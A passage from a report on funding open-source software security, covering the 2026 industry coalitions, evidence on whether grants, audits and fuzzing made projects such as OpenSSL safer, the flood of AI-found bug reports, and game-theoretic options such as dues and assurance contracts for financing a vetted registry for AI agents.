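| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Coordinates repairs and disclosure, and looks after abandoned packages | Seed money from Alpha-Omega, no sum | Everyone, through the original projects |
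| OSERA | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's financial-services arm | Repairs old versions that banks still use | Fees of $15,000 to $90,000 for ordinary members | Members get tested releases, and anyone can build from the code |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | Shares open AI models and security tools | No sum | Everyone, for the open tools |

Lightwell's $5 billion is 400 times the March grants, but the two aren't comparable. The $5 billion is an investment in a product that customers will pay for by subscription. Red Hat describes it as a commitment backed by more than 20,000 engineers. That is about $250,000 each, or perhaps a year's pay and overheads, so much of it could be the cost of people whom IBM and Red Hat already employ. Eleven financial firms, including Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Visa, were the early adopters.

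Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, launched the Athena coalition in mid-June with more than two dozen members. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026) quotes Chainguard's chief executive as saying that it had processed over 20,000 findings and patched 500 projects. Chainguard says members receive repaired versions through its product for 30 days before the flaw becomes public. The repair is a club good for that month, after which both outsiders and attackers can learn of the flaw.

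Less than two weeks later, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, whose 19 founding members include Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Citi and JPMorganChase. It promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer. This comes closest to what xz lacked, though xz might not have qualified because Collin was overstretched but still active.

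OSERA followed a day after Akrites. It is meant to repair the old software versions that banks keep running after the original project has moved on to newer ones. Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada and TD had tested the idea on four widely used Java frameworks. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes the cost of each bank doing this alone as a "hardening tax". FINOS publishes the code for every version OSERA maintains, so a bank can avoid the fee by building and testing the software itself.

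Partners in the fifth coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, contribute software instead of cash. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 of them and urges governments not to restrict open AI models. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* proposes an exchange that would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses and warn the parties affected. Such an exchange could have helped deployers that shared a test supplier, such as the four AI companies that used Irregular. The exchange is still only a proposal, open for comments.

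The five coalitions share many members. Seven of Lightwell's 11 early adopters also took part in at least one other coalition. JPMorganChase is in Lightwell, Athena and Akrites; Citi is in Lightwell, Akrites and OSERA; and Cisco is in Athena, Akrites and NVIDIA's alliance. Eight of the 19 founders of Akrites are partners in NVIDIA's alliance, which also lists Lightwell among its members' contributions. The Linux Foundation hosts three of the five coalitions.

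### Small change for the payers

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) that rewriting the most widely used open-source code once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the code had to write its own copy. The second figure, about 2,000 times the first, is roughly what companies save by sharing the code. It probably overstates the code's value, since companies without free code would buy products from one another and do without some of it.

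Alpha-Omega's grants in 2024 came to about 0.1% of the lower figure. If maintaining the code cost a tenth of its replacement price each year, the annual bill would be $415 million, and these grants would have covered about 1% of it. Employers who lend their staff, other funders and people like Collin would have to cover the rest.

The payers could afford more. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft had combined revenue of more than $1.2 trillion in their 2024 financial years, so the year's grants cost them less than $4 per million dollars of revenue. If those three had paid the whole $12.5 million of 2026, it would have been about $10 per million. These comparisons don't prove that they spend too little, because the right amount depends on how much damage another dollar would prevent, and software can be very valuable without needing much security work.

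### Money follows alarm

Heartbleed, in 2014, is the clearest case of a disaster bringing in money. The companies' funding went from almost nothing to $5.4 million in under eight weeks, and then nearly stopped. ACM Queue published an essay that year calling IT security "a game you can win only by losing first" and complaining that many other projects still had no support. A burst of pledges also came shortly after Log4Shell, with some pressure from the White House.

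Other cases fit less well. The OpenSSF raised its $10 million before Log4Shell, although after the SolarWinds attack of 2020 had made software suppliers a political issue. After the news site ProPublica reported in February 2015 that Werner Koch, who maintained the email-encryption program GnuPG almost alone, was going broke, Facebook and the payments company Stripe each promised him $50,000 a year, even though nothing had gone wrong with GnuPG. The xz backdoor, which Freund caught in time, did not obviously increase contributions to the companies' main fund, Alpha-Omega, whose target for 2025 was at least $5 million in renewed funding, only slightly more than it had granted in 2024. In 2026 the companies paid before a catastrophe because they expected one.

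Alarm predicts funding better than damage does. It comes from a disaster that many firms feel at once, a vivid story about one person, or a new technology that floods security teams with findings. A near miss seems to cause less alarm. Three major incidents are too few to be sure of this, and other flaws doubtless led to no fund.

The volunteer's dilemma does not easily explain why OpenSSL went at least five years without a sponsor before Heartbleed. Suppose six OpenSSL developers would have cost $1.5 million a year, and each of the initiative's first 12 backers would have gained $15 million from having them. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that none of the 12 pays in a given year is 8%. If each year's decision is independent, the chance of five such years in a row is about one in 300,000.

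The companies may instead have gained much less than $15 million each, in which case they were in a threshold game and needed somebody to organise them. Each agreed to pay only $100,000 a year, which shows that they thought the work worth that much, but not that any of them would have paid for all of it. Or they may never have considered whether to pay for it. Nicko van Someren, who ran the initiative, told Linux Magazine that Heartbleed made companies realise how dependent they had become on open-source components. A firm that doesn't know it depends on a library isn't waiting for a rival to maintain it. The companies agreed quickly once Zemlin telephoned, which is more consistent with either explanation than with years of deliberate waiting.

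### The same three companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft backed the 2014 initiative, the 2022 plan, Alpha-Omega and the 2026 grants. All three sell cloud computing that runs largely on open-source software, so they resemble Olson's large member, although there are three of them rather than one. Of the other companies that supported any of these efforts, only Intel and VMware supported two.

Microsoft, Google or AWS could have paid for Alpha-Omega alone. The $2.5 million from AWS would have covered almost nine-tenths of the grants made in 2023. In a volunteer's dilemma, each would be expected to wait for the others, but they split the bill. AWS joined ten months after Microsoft and Google had started paying, although it could have used the safer software without contributing. It might have wanted the credit, or a say in which projects received grants. Its contribution also added to what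 the first two sponsors had funded, because a larger fund can pay for more audits. To that extent, Alpha-Omega is a sum good, meaning that its benefit depends on the total contributed.

Of the two long-running funds, the Core Infrastructure Initiative began with three-year commitments and was short of money in its third year, while Alpha-Omega has grown since 2022. Alpha-Omega plans its staffing grants over several years because it found that losing a security engineer would do lasting harm. It also tries to make the organisations it supports less dependent on it, and its goal for 2025 was for a third of them to find at least one other source of money for security. But a durable fund for the largest projects doesn't help most of the others. In September 2025, more than 11 years after Heartbleed, the operators of the main package registries wrote in the joint statement published by the Eclipse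 Foundation that most maintainers of critical projects still received little or no sustained support.

### Too many volunteers, or several businesses

Five coalitions in one summer look like the duplication that the experiments found in large groups, and some of the duplication is real. Athena and Akrites both collect findings in confidence, repair the code and then disclose the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* noted the similarity. Lightwell and OSERA both supply banks with repaired versions of the software they run. When the Linux Foundation announced OSERA, it warned that separate efforts of this kind, though individually valuable, risked fragmentation and dependence on particular vendors.

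Volunteers who duplicate each other's work waste their own money and can also create more work for maintainers. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds complained that the Linux kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. If two coalitions send a maintainer different patches for the same flaw, the maintainer has more work than if neither had volunteered. Akrites exists partly to prevent such duplication, but it can do so only if the other coalitions send their findings through it.

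The companies knew that others had volunteered, however, whereas players in the volunteer's dilemma choose without knowing what the others will do. Chainguard had launched its own coalition less than two weeks before it became a founder of Akrites, and OSERA's founders described their work as a complement to Akrites. A firm that joins three coalitions may be hedging against the failure of one of them, or it may want to take part wherever the others are deciding how disclosure will work. Some of the overlap may also come from plans that started separately, since FINOS had begun exploring shared repairs in late 2025.

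The prospect of sales explains more of the summer's work than volunteering does. IBM and Red Hat will charge for Lightwell, and Athena delivers its repairs through a Chainguard product. Moderne, which led the work on OSERA, sells the technology that repairs old code. NVIDIA's chips run the open models that its alliance promotes. A company that earns money from supplying a good has no reason to wait for a rival to supply it. These commercial interests don't make the repairs less useful, and some of the work is plainly more than publicity, since Akrites has been recruiting engineers and OSERA's pilot produced working software. The March grants and the contributions to Akrites are closer to volunteering, and the only published sum among them is $12.5 million.

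The most important change for deployers is who joined. No bank was among the 17 backers of 2014 or the six of 2022, although banks depended on the same software. In 2026 they were in four of the five coalitions from the start, and Capital One and Visa joined the fifth. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because they had used AI models to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. Lightwell, Athena and OSERA also each offered banks something that non-payers would get later or have to assemble themselves.

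## Whether the money made open-source software safer

The calculations so far have assumed that a facility works once somebody pays for it. Firms can't be sure of that, and doubt makes them less likely to pay. Suppose the ten firms think the $1 million registry has a 60% chance of delivering its $2 million benefit. The expected benefit is then $1.2 million, and the chance in the mixed equilibrium that nobody supplies the registry rises from 46% to 82%. At 50%, no firm would have a reason to pay. Funders have made grants for open-source security for more than a decade, but most of the evidence on whether such money works comes from the funders themselves.

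### Funded and unfunded projects compared

The cleanest test would be to pick grant recipients at random and compare them with the applicants who missed out, but nobody appears to have done this for open-source security. Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms*, observe that earlier research was mostly about which projects receive money. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) describes the effects of direct sponsorship on software development as understudied.

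The nearest substitute is *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), which didn't measure security and was written by an employee of Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public funder. It compared 12 code repositories that the agency had funded with 62 similar ones that it hadn't. The funded repositories had more than twice as many code changes as they would have had without the funding, but no significant increase in contributors or resolved issues. The central estimate was that resolved issues also more than doubled, but with only 12 funded repositories, it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

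Domenech Burin would have preferred to compare the funded projects with others that the agency had shortlisted but couldn't afford, but those projects hadn't agreed to let researchers use their data. A funder could ask for that consent on its application form and draw lots whenever it had more good applicants than it could fund. Comparing the funded and unfunded applicants would then cost little and provide better evidence than any existing study.

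DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) covers far more projects but provides weaker evidence about cause. It grades the 1,000 most popular packages on each of PyPI and npm using OpenSSF's Scorecard, an automated tool that scores security practices, such as signing releases, from 0 to 10. On PyPI, packages scored about a point higher if the organisation behind them received sponsorship through GitHub, or if they had money from the fundraising site Open Collective or from Tidelift, a company that passes corporate money to maintainers. On npm, only GitHub sponsorship of the organisation and Open Collective money were associated with clearly higher scores.

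Well-run projects may find it easier to attract money, as DFRLab acknowledges. Some of the link is also automatic, because Tidelift requires its projects to have a security policy, which counts towards their Scorecard scores. Tidelift's own test provides better evidence about cause. It paid 26 projects to improve their scores, which rose steadily over 20 months while those of other projects stagnated or fell. So paying projects to adopt security practices can work, but Scorecard can't show whether those practices stop attacks.

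### OpenSSL's code after 2014

The best evidence about security itself comes from OpenSSL. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, followed the project to the end of 2019. By December 2014, eight months after Heartbleed, it had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. Four were full-time developers, two paid by the Core Infrastructure Initiative and two through donations. The team wrote its first release and security policies and began reviewing every change. In February 2015 it started a clean-up that removed about a tenth of the code. Code changes rose from about 46 a month to almost 170.

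| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported per year | 4 | 30 | 7 |
| Average severity (out of 10) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Most of the flaws reported in OpenSSL after the money arrived were old, so the jump in reports doesn't mean the software had become more dangerous. Only five of the 91 flaws reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, and few people had been looking for the rest. Likewise, a registry may report hardly any malicious entries because it has few or because nobody is checking.

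How much of the improvement was due to money is harder to say. Walden studied one project and had no comparison group, and Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL a lot of unpaid attention. In the years after Heartbleed, 554 people contributed code, compared with 51 in the 16 years before, and most of the newcomers made a single change. Within a month of Heartbleed, developers were again fixing problems found by an outside scanning service, which hadn't appeared in their change records since 2009. That was probably too soon for a grant to be the cause. But the big clean-up began only once the project had staff and policies, as one would expect if paid time mattered.

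OpenSSL still had serious flaws. In January 2026 it disclosed 12 more, all of which the security company AISLE had found using AI. According to an account quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026), the US standards agency scored one at 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and three dated from 1998 to 2000. Two decades of audits and automated testing had missed them.

### Fuzzing and audits

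Much of that automated testing was fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016. It covers more than 1,000 projects and has helped them find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026). Repaired defects are better evidence of safer software than a list of grants. Nobody knows how many of these defects other people would have found anyway, or how many an attacker would have used.

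Commissioned audits have produced smaller totals. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges outside reviews of code, published 24 audits in 2025. Its *2025 Annual Report* counts 231 findings with security impact from its work for almost 50 projects, or about five each. According to OSTIF, the Sovereign Tech Agency spent about $777,000 in 2023 and 2024 on audits of at least eight projects, an average of less than $100,000 each. Many large companies could justify paying that alone, so a single audit of widely used code fits the volunteer's dilemma well.

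OpenSSL's records allow a rough comparison of auditing and fuzzing. Auditors hired by the Core Infrastructure Initiative examined the code in 2016 and reported several possible flaws, including two that might have let attackers run their own programs. Only one of OpenSSL's published vulnerability reports credits these auditors. Sixteen reports name the technique that found the flaw, which was fuzzing in every case, and nine of the sixteen name OSS-Fuzz.

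This comparison is somewhat unfair to audits, because most of the reports don't name a technique and an audit can be most useful before a release. A review arranged by OSTIF found two flaws in a new version of OpenSSL early enough for the developers to fix them before anyone installed it. But an audit covers only the code that exists at the time, while a fuzzer can also test every later change.

### Resident engineers and training

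Alpha-Omega's 26 resident security engineers started work in May 2026, too recently for a study like Walden's. Alpha-Omega projects that they will validate, sort or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or around 11 a week for each engineer. It extrapolated this figure, which it describes as unaudited, from two-week surveys of the engineers. Dismissing a false report counts the same in the total as repairing a dangerous flaw. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) likewise lists what each recipient did, such as testing a new release system at the Apache Software Foundation, but doesn't show whether attacks became harder.

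The clearest results so far come from Drupal, an open-source system for running websites. Alpha-Omega reports that Drupal issued 256 security advisories from June to October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years. As with OpenSSL, a burst of advisories suggests that people are finding and dealing with old flaws, though AI tools would have increased the number even without a grant.

Drupal spent its grant on part of several people's time, and its reasoning was sound. Farriss, in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*, explains that an engineer there can't approve their own fix, so a single full-time engineer would have produced work faster than volunteers could review it. Drupal therefore paid one person to write fixes, two experienced members of its volunteer security team to review them, and another to look after its servers and distribution systems. In six weeks they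 resolved ten security issues. The proposal had promised at least eight in six months, though that target may have been low.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives smaller sums to more projects. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a round of more than $500,000. Each project received $6,000 during a three-week training course and was due another $2,000 at a six-month check-in and $2,000 after a year. One participant, OpenClaw, the project behind the ClawHub marketplace, wrote an incident response plan and audited its automated workflows, which should help firms whose agents use ClawHub. However, the published results mostly describe new procedures and share grateful comments from maintainers, and they don't count incidents avoided. The later payments do give GitHub a chance to check that projects still use what they learned.

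### More reports than people to read them

Another objection to security grants is that money isn't what maintainers lack most. In 2026 AI tools found flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them. By April 2026 the kernel security list that Linus Torvalds called almost unmanageable was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, according to Willy Tarreau (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Duplicate reports arrived almost every day. OpenSSL received a report of one flaw from AISLE and a report of the same flaw from Anthropic 63 days later.

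Better reports can take longer to handle. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, could dismiss many of the worthless reports of 2025 because the functions they described didn't exist. According to his *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), assessing a current report takes hours to days, but fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. The security team often has to decide whether a genuine bug is also a security risk, which requires knowing how people use the program.

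His slides include an example from Contrast Security, which has its own security tools to promote. An AI scan of one company's application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would have taken $128,000 of engineers' time to review. That estimate works out to about $72 an hour if each finding takes half an hour, or 1,780 hours in all. A donor who paid for such a scan and left the review to volunteers would have covered about 0.25% of the total cost.

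Ordinary code contributions add to maintainers' work. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Those running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of submitted changes were low quality or AI-generated, and burnout was their greatest worry. Large projects have more people to share the work, but the amount of work apparently grows even faster.

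Greg Kroah-Hartman was partly right that grants alone wouldn't solve this, because few people know the Linux kernel well enough to judge a report. Domenech Burin reaches a similar conclusion about maintainers' capacity. But grants can pay for people's time, including that of staff at the OpenSSF, which Kroah-Hartman wanted help from. OpenSSL, which had been too short of people to fulfil all its contracts, had four full-time developers eight months after Heartbleed. Drupal was faster still, because it paid reviewers who already had the community's trust.

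The shortage of experts is therefore mainly a reason to hire early. Funding can quickly buy more of an existing expert's time, but a new reviewer needs months to learn the code and, after the xz backdoor, probably longer to be trusted to publish releases. Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser said in the Linux Foundation's March announcement that its audits and embedded experts had "proven that targeted investment works". The published evidence makes this plausible but falls well short of proof.

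### AI that writes the fixes

AI tools may be able to clear the backlog, even if they caused it. OpenSSL's developers accepted patches written by AISLE's system in five of the 12 cases from January 2026. Trail of Bits, a security company running a similar effort across 70 codebases, had reported 2,036 potential bugs by August 2026, of which 1,357 had been confirmed as real. Projects had merged 466 fixes, and another 213 were awaiting a decision. AI can make useful repairs, but about a third of the reports remained unconfirmed and many of the confirmed bugs had no merged fix.

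Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached AI-written patches to some of its reports. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that finding more flaws had increased the burden on maintainers. Fuzzing suits automatic repair because it produces an input that crashes the program, so the system can test whether a patch stops the crash without breaking anything else. The patching service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and it sends no patches to projects that refuse AI-written code. During the trial, Google's engineers review every patch by hand.

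That last step matters most for maintainers, because writing the patch is usually quick. Somebody still has to decide whether the AI is right, but the donor can pay for this work instead of leaving it to the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. That is about 16 per project, which a maintainer can deal with. Companies that want to help could adopt a minimum standard of sending only reports their own staff have checked.

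### What kept working after the first grant

Most of OpenSSL's gains lasted until at least 2019. The developers kept their review rules and automated tests, and the number of tests grew from 42 at the time of Heartbleed to 152. The code's formatting became slightly less consistent after the clean-up, but remained far better than before. A one-off payment can therefore have lasting effects if it sets up something that takes little effort to continue. Practices that take regular effort are more likely to lapse. In Tidelift's test, 55% of the maintainers were neutral about continuing the work on their scores or unlikely to do so without payment.

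It also helps if somebody is responsible for the work after the first results arrive. Google has run OSS-Fuzz for ten years. An audit firm's job normally ends with its report, and an understaffed project may have nobody to act on the findings. Woeste (2026), of OSTIF, wrote of a "growing debt of reported vulnerabilities", and OSTIF now has six researchers working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues. Audits are still worth buying, but their budgets should include time for repairs.

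Each resident engineer works under contract to the open-source body they serve, so an organisation is responsible for them. The weakness of the arrangement is its six-month term, because Alpha-Omega itself found that losing such an engineer does lasting harm. Farriss wants long-term funding instead of one-time support, and so does the foundation behind the Erlang programming language, where published vulnerabilities rose from one in January to 80 in August. Both stand to gain from such funding, but an engineer who spends the first two months learning a project has only four left to use that knowledge.

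The same applies to a vetted registry for AI agents. In the earlier skill marketplace example, checking the scanner's warnings took about 300 hours. If a trade association paid for the scanner but not for the review time, the registry's staff would be in the same position as curl's maintainers are now. The association would do better to hire reviewers first and add scanners only as fast as the reviewers can check the warnings.

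## Choosing a voluntary arrangement

A registry's reviewers must be paid every year, so its organisers have to decide who pays them and what happens if a payer drops out. Without a law requiring payment, firms have four main options: one firm supplies the registry, all of them pay dues, each promises to pay if enough others do, or an operator charges for access. For the ten firms that would each gain $2 million a year from a registry costing $1 million a year, any of these options can deliver the full joint net gain of $19 million a year. The options differ in who bears the cost and how easily they collapse.

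### A named lead supplier

If the firms name one supplier, they don't have to guess who will provide the registry or risk duplicating it. The other nine firms don't have to pay, and the supplier has no reason to quit if the registry would close without it.

Getting a firm to accept the role is harder. The supplier would gain $1 million a year, which is no less than each firm expects in the mixed equilibrium. But in experiments, people in larger groups volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts. If each of the other nine firms had a 20% chance of volunteering, a firm that declined would gain $1.73 million on average, about $730,000 more than if it accepted. The other nine could make up the difference by paying about $81,000 each, and they would still do better than if all ten decided separately. Public credit, control over the design or a product to sell alongside the registry could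 also make up the difference.

A lead supplier can give up control of a shared tool and keep working on it, as Anthropic did with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. In December 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that Anthropic was donating it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month. Anthropic promised to keep investing in the protocol and maintaining its core infrastructure. The foundation's board controls budgets and admits new projects, while the protocol's existing maintainers still make the technical decisions. For a rival that builds on MCP, this lowers the risk that Anthropic will later change the terms to suit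 itself.

The protocol has done well since. A new version of the specification came out in July 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes it as a break with earlier versions, particularly for deployments that run across many servers. In October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had grown from three projects to ten. The latest additions include Agent Skills, Anthropic's format for writing skills, and Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which adds to an already good supply of free sandbox software.

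However, Anthropic donated a protocol and a format, and neither donation funds checks on the tools and skills that people build with them. The MCP Registry, for instance, still had nobody in charge of automated monitoring in April 2026. When a lead-supplier arrangement goes wrong, it is usually because nobody is responsible for the dull work, even though the software remains available and new versions may keep appearing. Unanswered security reports are an early sign of this.

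The supplier may also leave altogether. If it has a 10% chance of cutting the budget each year, it has a 41% chance of doing so within five years. The firms can prepare by requiring six months' notice and naming a second firm to take over.

### Shared dues

If the ten firms split the bill equally, each pays $100,000 and gains $1.9 million. This is fairer than having one firm pay for everything, and a manager can approve $100,000 more easily than $1 million. But a firm could save its $100,000 by leaving if the other nine covered its share, and they would rather pay about $11,000 more each than lose the registry. If firms kept leaving, the last one would have to pay the whole bill, and the group would be back in the volunteer's dilemma.

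If dues only just cover the costs, the registry runs short when even one member leaves. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of lapsing in a given year. With dues of $100,000, the chance of a shortfall is 40%. Raising dues to $125,000 would let eight members cover the costs and reduce that chance to about 1%. In most years the extra money would go into a reserve.

Contracts can help a little. The Linux Foundation refuses refunds to members who resign from one of its funds, the x402 foundation, and has members acknowledge that its services would suffer if they didn't pay. This protects the current year's budget but doesn't oblige anyone to renew.

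The main example among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Member fees fund it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for the first year and $3 million for the second. If the six companies on its board had paid equal shares of that second-year revenue, each would have paid $500,000. That is very little for companies of this size, and the Forum mostly produces what a small staff can by coordinating its members' experts. It has published guidance on testing and managing risks, and it recently released a method for rating jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Outsiders can comment on that method until 21 December 2026, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF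 Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

In March 2025 the members also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. All four companies with incidents in Irregular's test environments in 2026 were members. As the Forum describes them, the agreement's categories are about flaws in models, attacks on models and what models can do, so a contractor's misconfigured test environment doesn't clearly fit any of them. A similar agreement among deployers should therefore cover their shared suppliers.

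The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which has been less durable than the Forum. The four founding companies and several philanthropists put about $12 million into the fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and, in November 2025, $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals. One grant paid for a test of whether models can help with laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test. But the organisation that first ran the fund closed in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrow research projects. It mentions no plan to refill the fund. Raising money once is a reasonable way to finance research grants, but it wouldn't suit a registry.

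The Agentic AI Foundation has a much wider membership. It had 190 members in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), and 305 by October, when it announced that Royal Bank of Canada had joined. The Stack reported that each of the eight top-tier members had paid $350,000, or $2.8 million in total. The bank joined at the next tier, for which the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists a fee of $200,000, or $220,000 for a firm new to the Linux Foundation.

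None of these firms had to pay to use MCP. Their dues buy influence, publicity and invitations to events, which Mancur Olson would have called "selective incentives" because only contributors receive them. This is a promising way to raise money for a public good, but a foundation may spend too much of its dues on what attracts members, such as conferences, and too little on work that benefits everyone, such as reviewing suspicious tools.

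Let's Encrypt is closer to a safety facility that deployers might want. This non-profit service issues the digital certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. Anyone can get one for free, and sponsors such as technology companies pay most of the cost. At the end of 2018 it served more than 150 million websites and had a budget of $3.6 million for 2019, or about 2.4 cents per site. The cost is this low because software checks each applicant's control of a domain, with no human review. A registry could verify its publishers almost as cheaply, but it could not investigate suspicious skills at such a low cost.

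Even a successful service has to economise. In 2025 Let's Encrypt stopped emailing users whose certificates were about to expire, partly because the emails cost tens of thousands of dollars a year. The cut was sensible because most users renew automatically. A registry whose dues are too low is more likely to cut something important, for example by no longer handling malware reports at weekends. Its members should check both that its accounts balance and how long it takes to remove a malicious package.

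### Conditional pledges

Dues help only once firms agree to pay them, and a firm may hesitate to sign up before it knows who else will. A conditional pledge, or assurance contract, binds its signers only if enough firms sign.

Suppose each of the ten firms promises $100,000 on condition that all ten sign. If the other nine have signed, a firm that refuses cancels the arrangement, so it saves $100,000 but loses the $2 million benefit. If another firm refuses, signing costs nothing. No firm can therefore do better by refusing, whatever it expects the others to do.

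Waiting becomes attractive again if the contract needs fewer signatures. If five are enough and those who sign split the bill, a firm that expects five others to sign can hold back and save about $167,000. When identical firms sign with some probability, the equilibrium follows from comparing what signatures achieve with what they cost:

1. Let k be the number of signatures needed. If exactly k firms sign, each signature is decisive and gains its firm b. The firms' total expected gain from decisive signatures is therefore kb times the chance that exactly k sign.
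2. The firms together pay c whenever at least k sign, so their total expected bill is c times that chance.
3. Firms are indifferent between signing and refusing when these totals are equal. The chance that exactly k sign, divided by the chance that at least k do, must then equal r/k.

With one signature, this is the cost-sharing game that Weesie and Franzen analysed. The results below are for the ten firms, where r is 0.5.

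| Signatures needed | Each firm signs | No registry | Expected joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | $14.2 million |
| 2 | 31% | 13% | $16.6 million |
| 5 | 71% | 4% | $18.2 million |
| 9 | 99.4% | 0.15% | $19.0 million |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | $19.0 million |

Requiring everyone to sign looks best here only because all ten firms are able to. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being unable to, perhaps because of a budget freeze. A contract that needs all ten would then fail 40% of the time. One that needs eight would fail only about 1% of the time, and every firm that could sign still would. Because two rivals might be unable to sign, each signature is worth about $126,000 on average, more than the expected bill of $104,000. With a threshold of seven, firms would again start declining to sign. Organisers should therefore set the threshold a little below full participation.

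A firm that is sure the contract will fail has no reason to have a lawyer review it, and if all ten are sure of this, nobody signs. Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed a remedy in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. The organiser promises a bonus to everyone who signs if too few others do. With all ten signatures required and a bonus of $20,000, a firm that signs gains $1.9 million if the other nine sign and $20,000 if they don't. A firm that refuses gains nothing in either case. Signing is the better choice whatever the others do, so in theory all ten sign and the organiser never pays a bonus. At worst, nine firms sign and the organiser owes them $180,000.

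In the experiments in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), bonuses increased the share of projects that reached their funding target. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas then tested bonuses for early contributors only, in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021). These worked as well as bonuses for everyone and cost less, and bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more. This matters for a registry because the first few signatures may be the hardest to get. But the participants played for small sums, and a trade association would have to find somebody to guarantee the bonuses.

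A bonus doesn't stop free riding when a contract needs only some of the firms to sign. A firm that is sure the contract will succeed without its signature has no reason to care about a bonus paid only if it fails. Firms that gain little from the registry might also sign in the hope that the contract fails, so the bonus should be small.

Outside the laboratory, the best-known use of conditional pledges is the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which charges backers only if a project reaches its target. Roughly two in five projects do, so the method is workable. That rate is weak evidence about how a registry would do, however, because many Kickstarter projects fail when few people want them. There is no well-known case of companies funding AI safety infrastructure this way.

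Some theoretical work covers AI companies, but it concerns promises to behave safely rather than promises to pay. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which taking precautions costs money and slows a company down, while skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Before the race, two companies can promise to take precautions. The promise binds only if both agree, and either the other company or an outside institution can then punish a company that breaks it by slowing that company down. A company that declines to promise can take risks without punishment. When the risk is low enough that speed benefits everyone, this exemption avoids the harm of punishing all risk-taking. When safety is better for everyone but each company prefers to rush, promises backed by punishment produce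 more safe behaviour in the model than punishment alone.

Han and colleagues include sanctions because firms in their model can promise safety and then ignore it. A pledge of money is easier to enforce than a pledge to install packages only from a vetted registry, because everyone can see whether a firm has paid, while checking what it installs would require inspections.

If signatures stall just short of the threshold, the organiser may be tempted to extend the deadline or accept fewer. If firms expect this, they can refuse to sign without putting the registry at risk, and the contract loses its main advantage. Pledges should also cover several years, because annual renewal would give firms a new chance to hold out each year.

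### Fees and member-only access

If an operator can keep non-payers out, no firm gains by waiting for a rival to pay, so the firms don't need to coordinate. The operator could charge each of the ten firms $100,000, or charge $150,000 and use the extra $500,000 for upkeep. The registry still needs financing before the first subscriptions arrive, which an investor or vendor can provide in the hope of a return.

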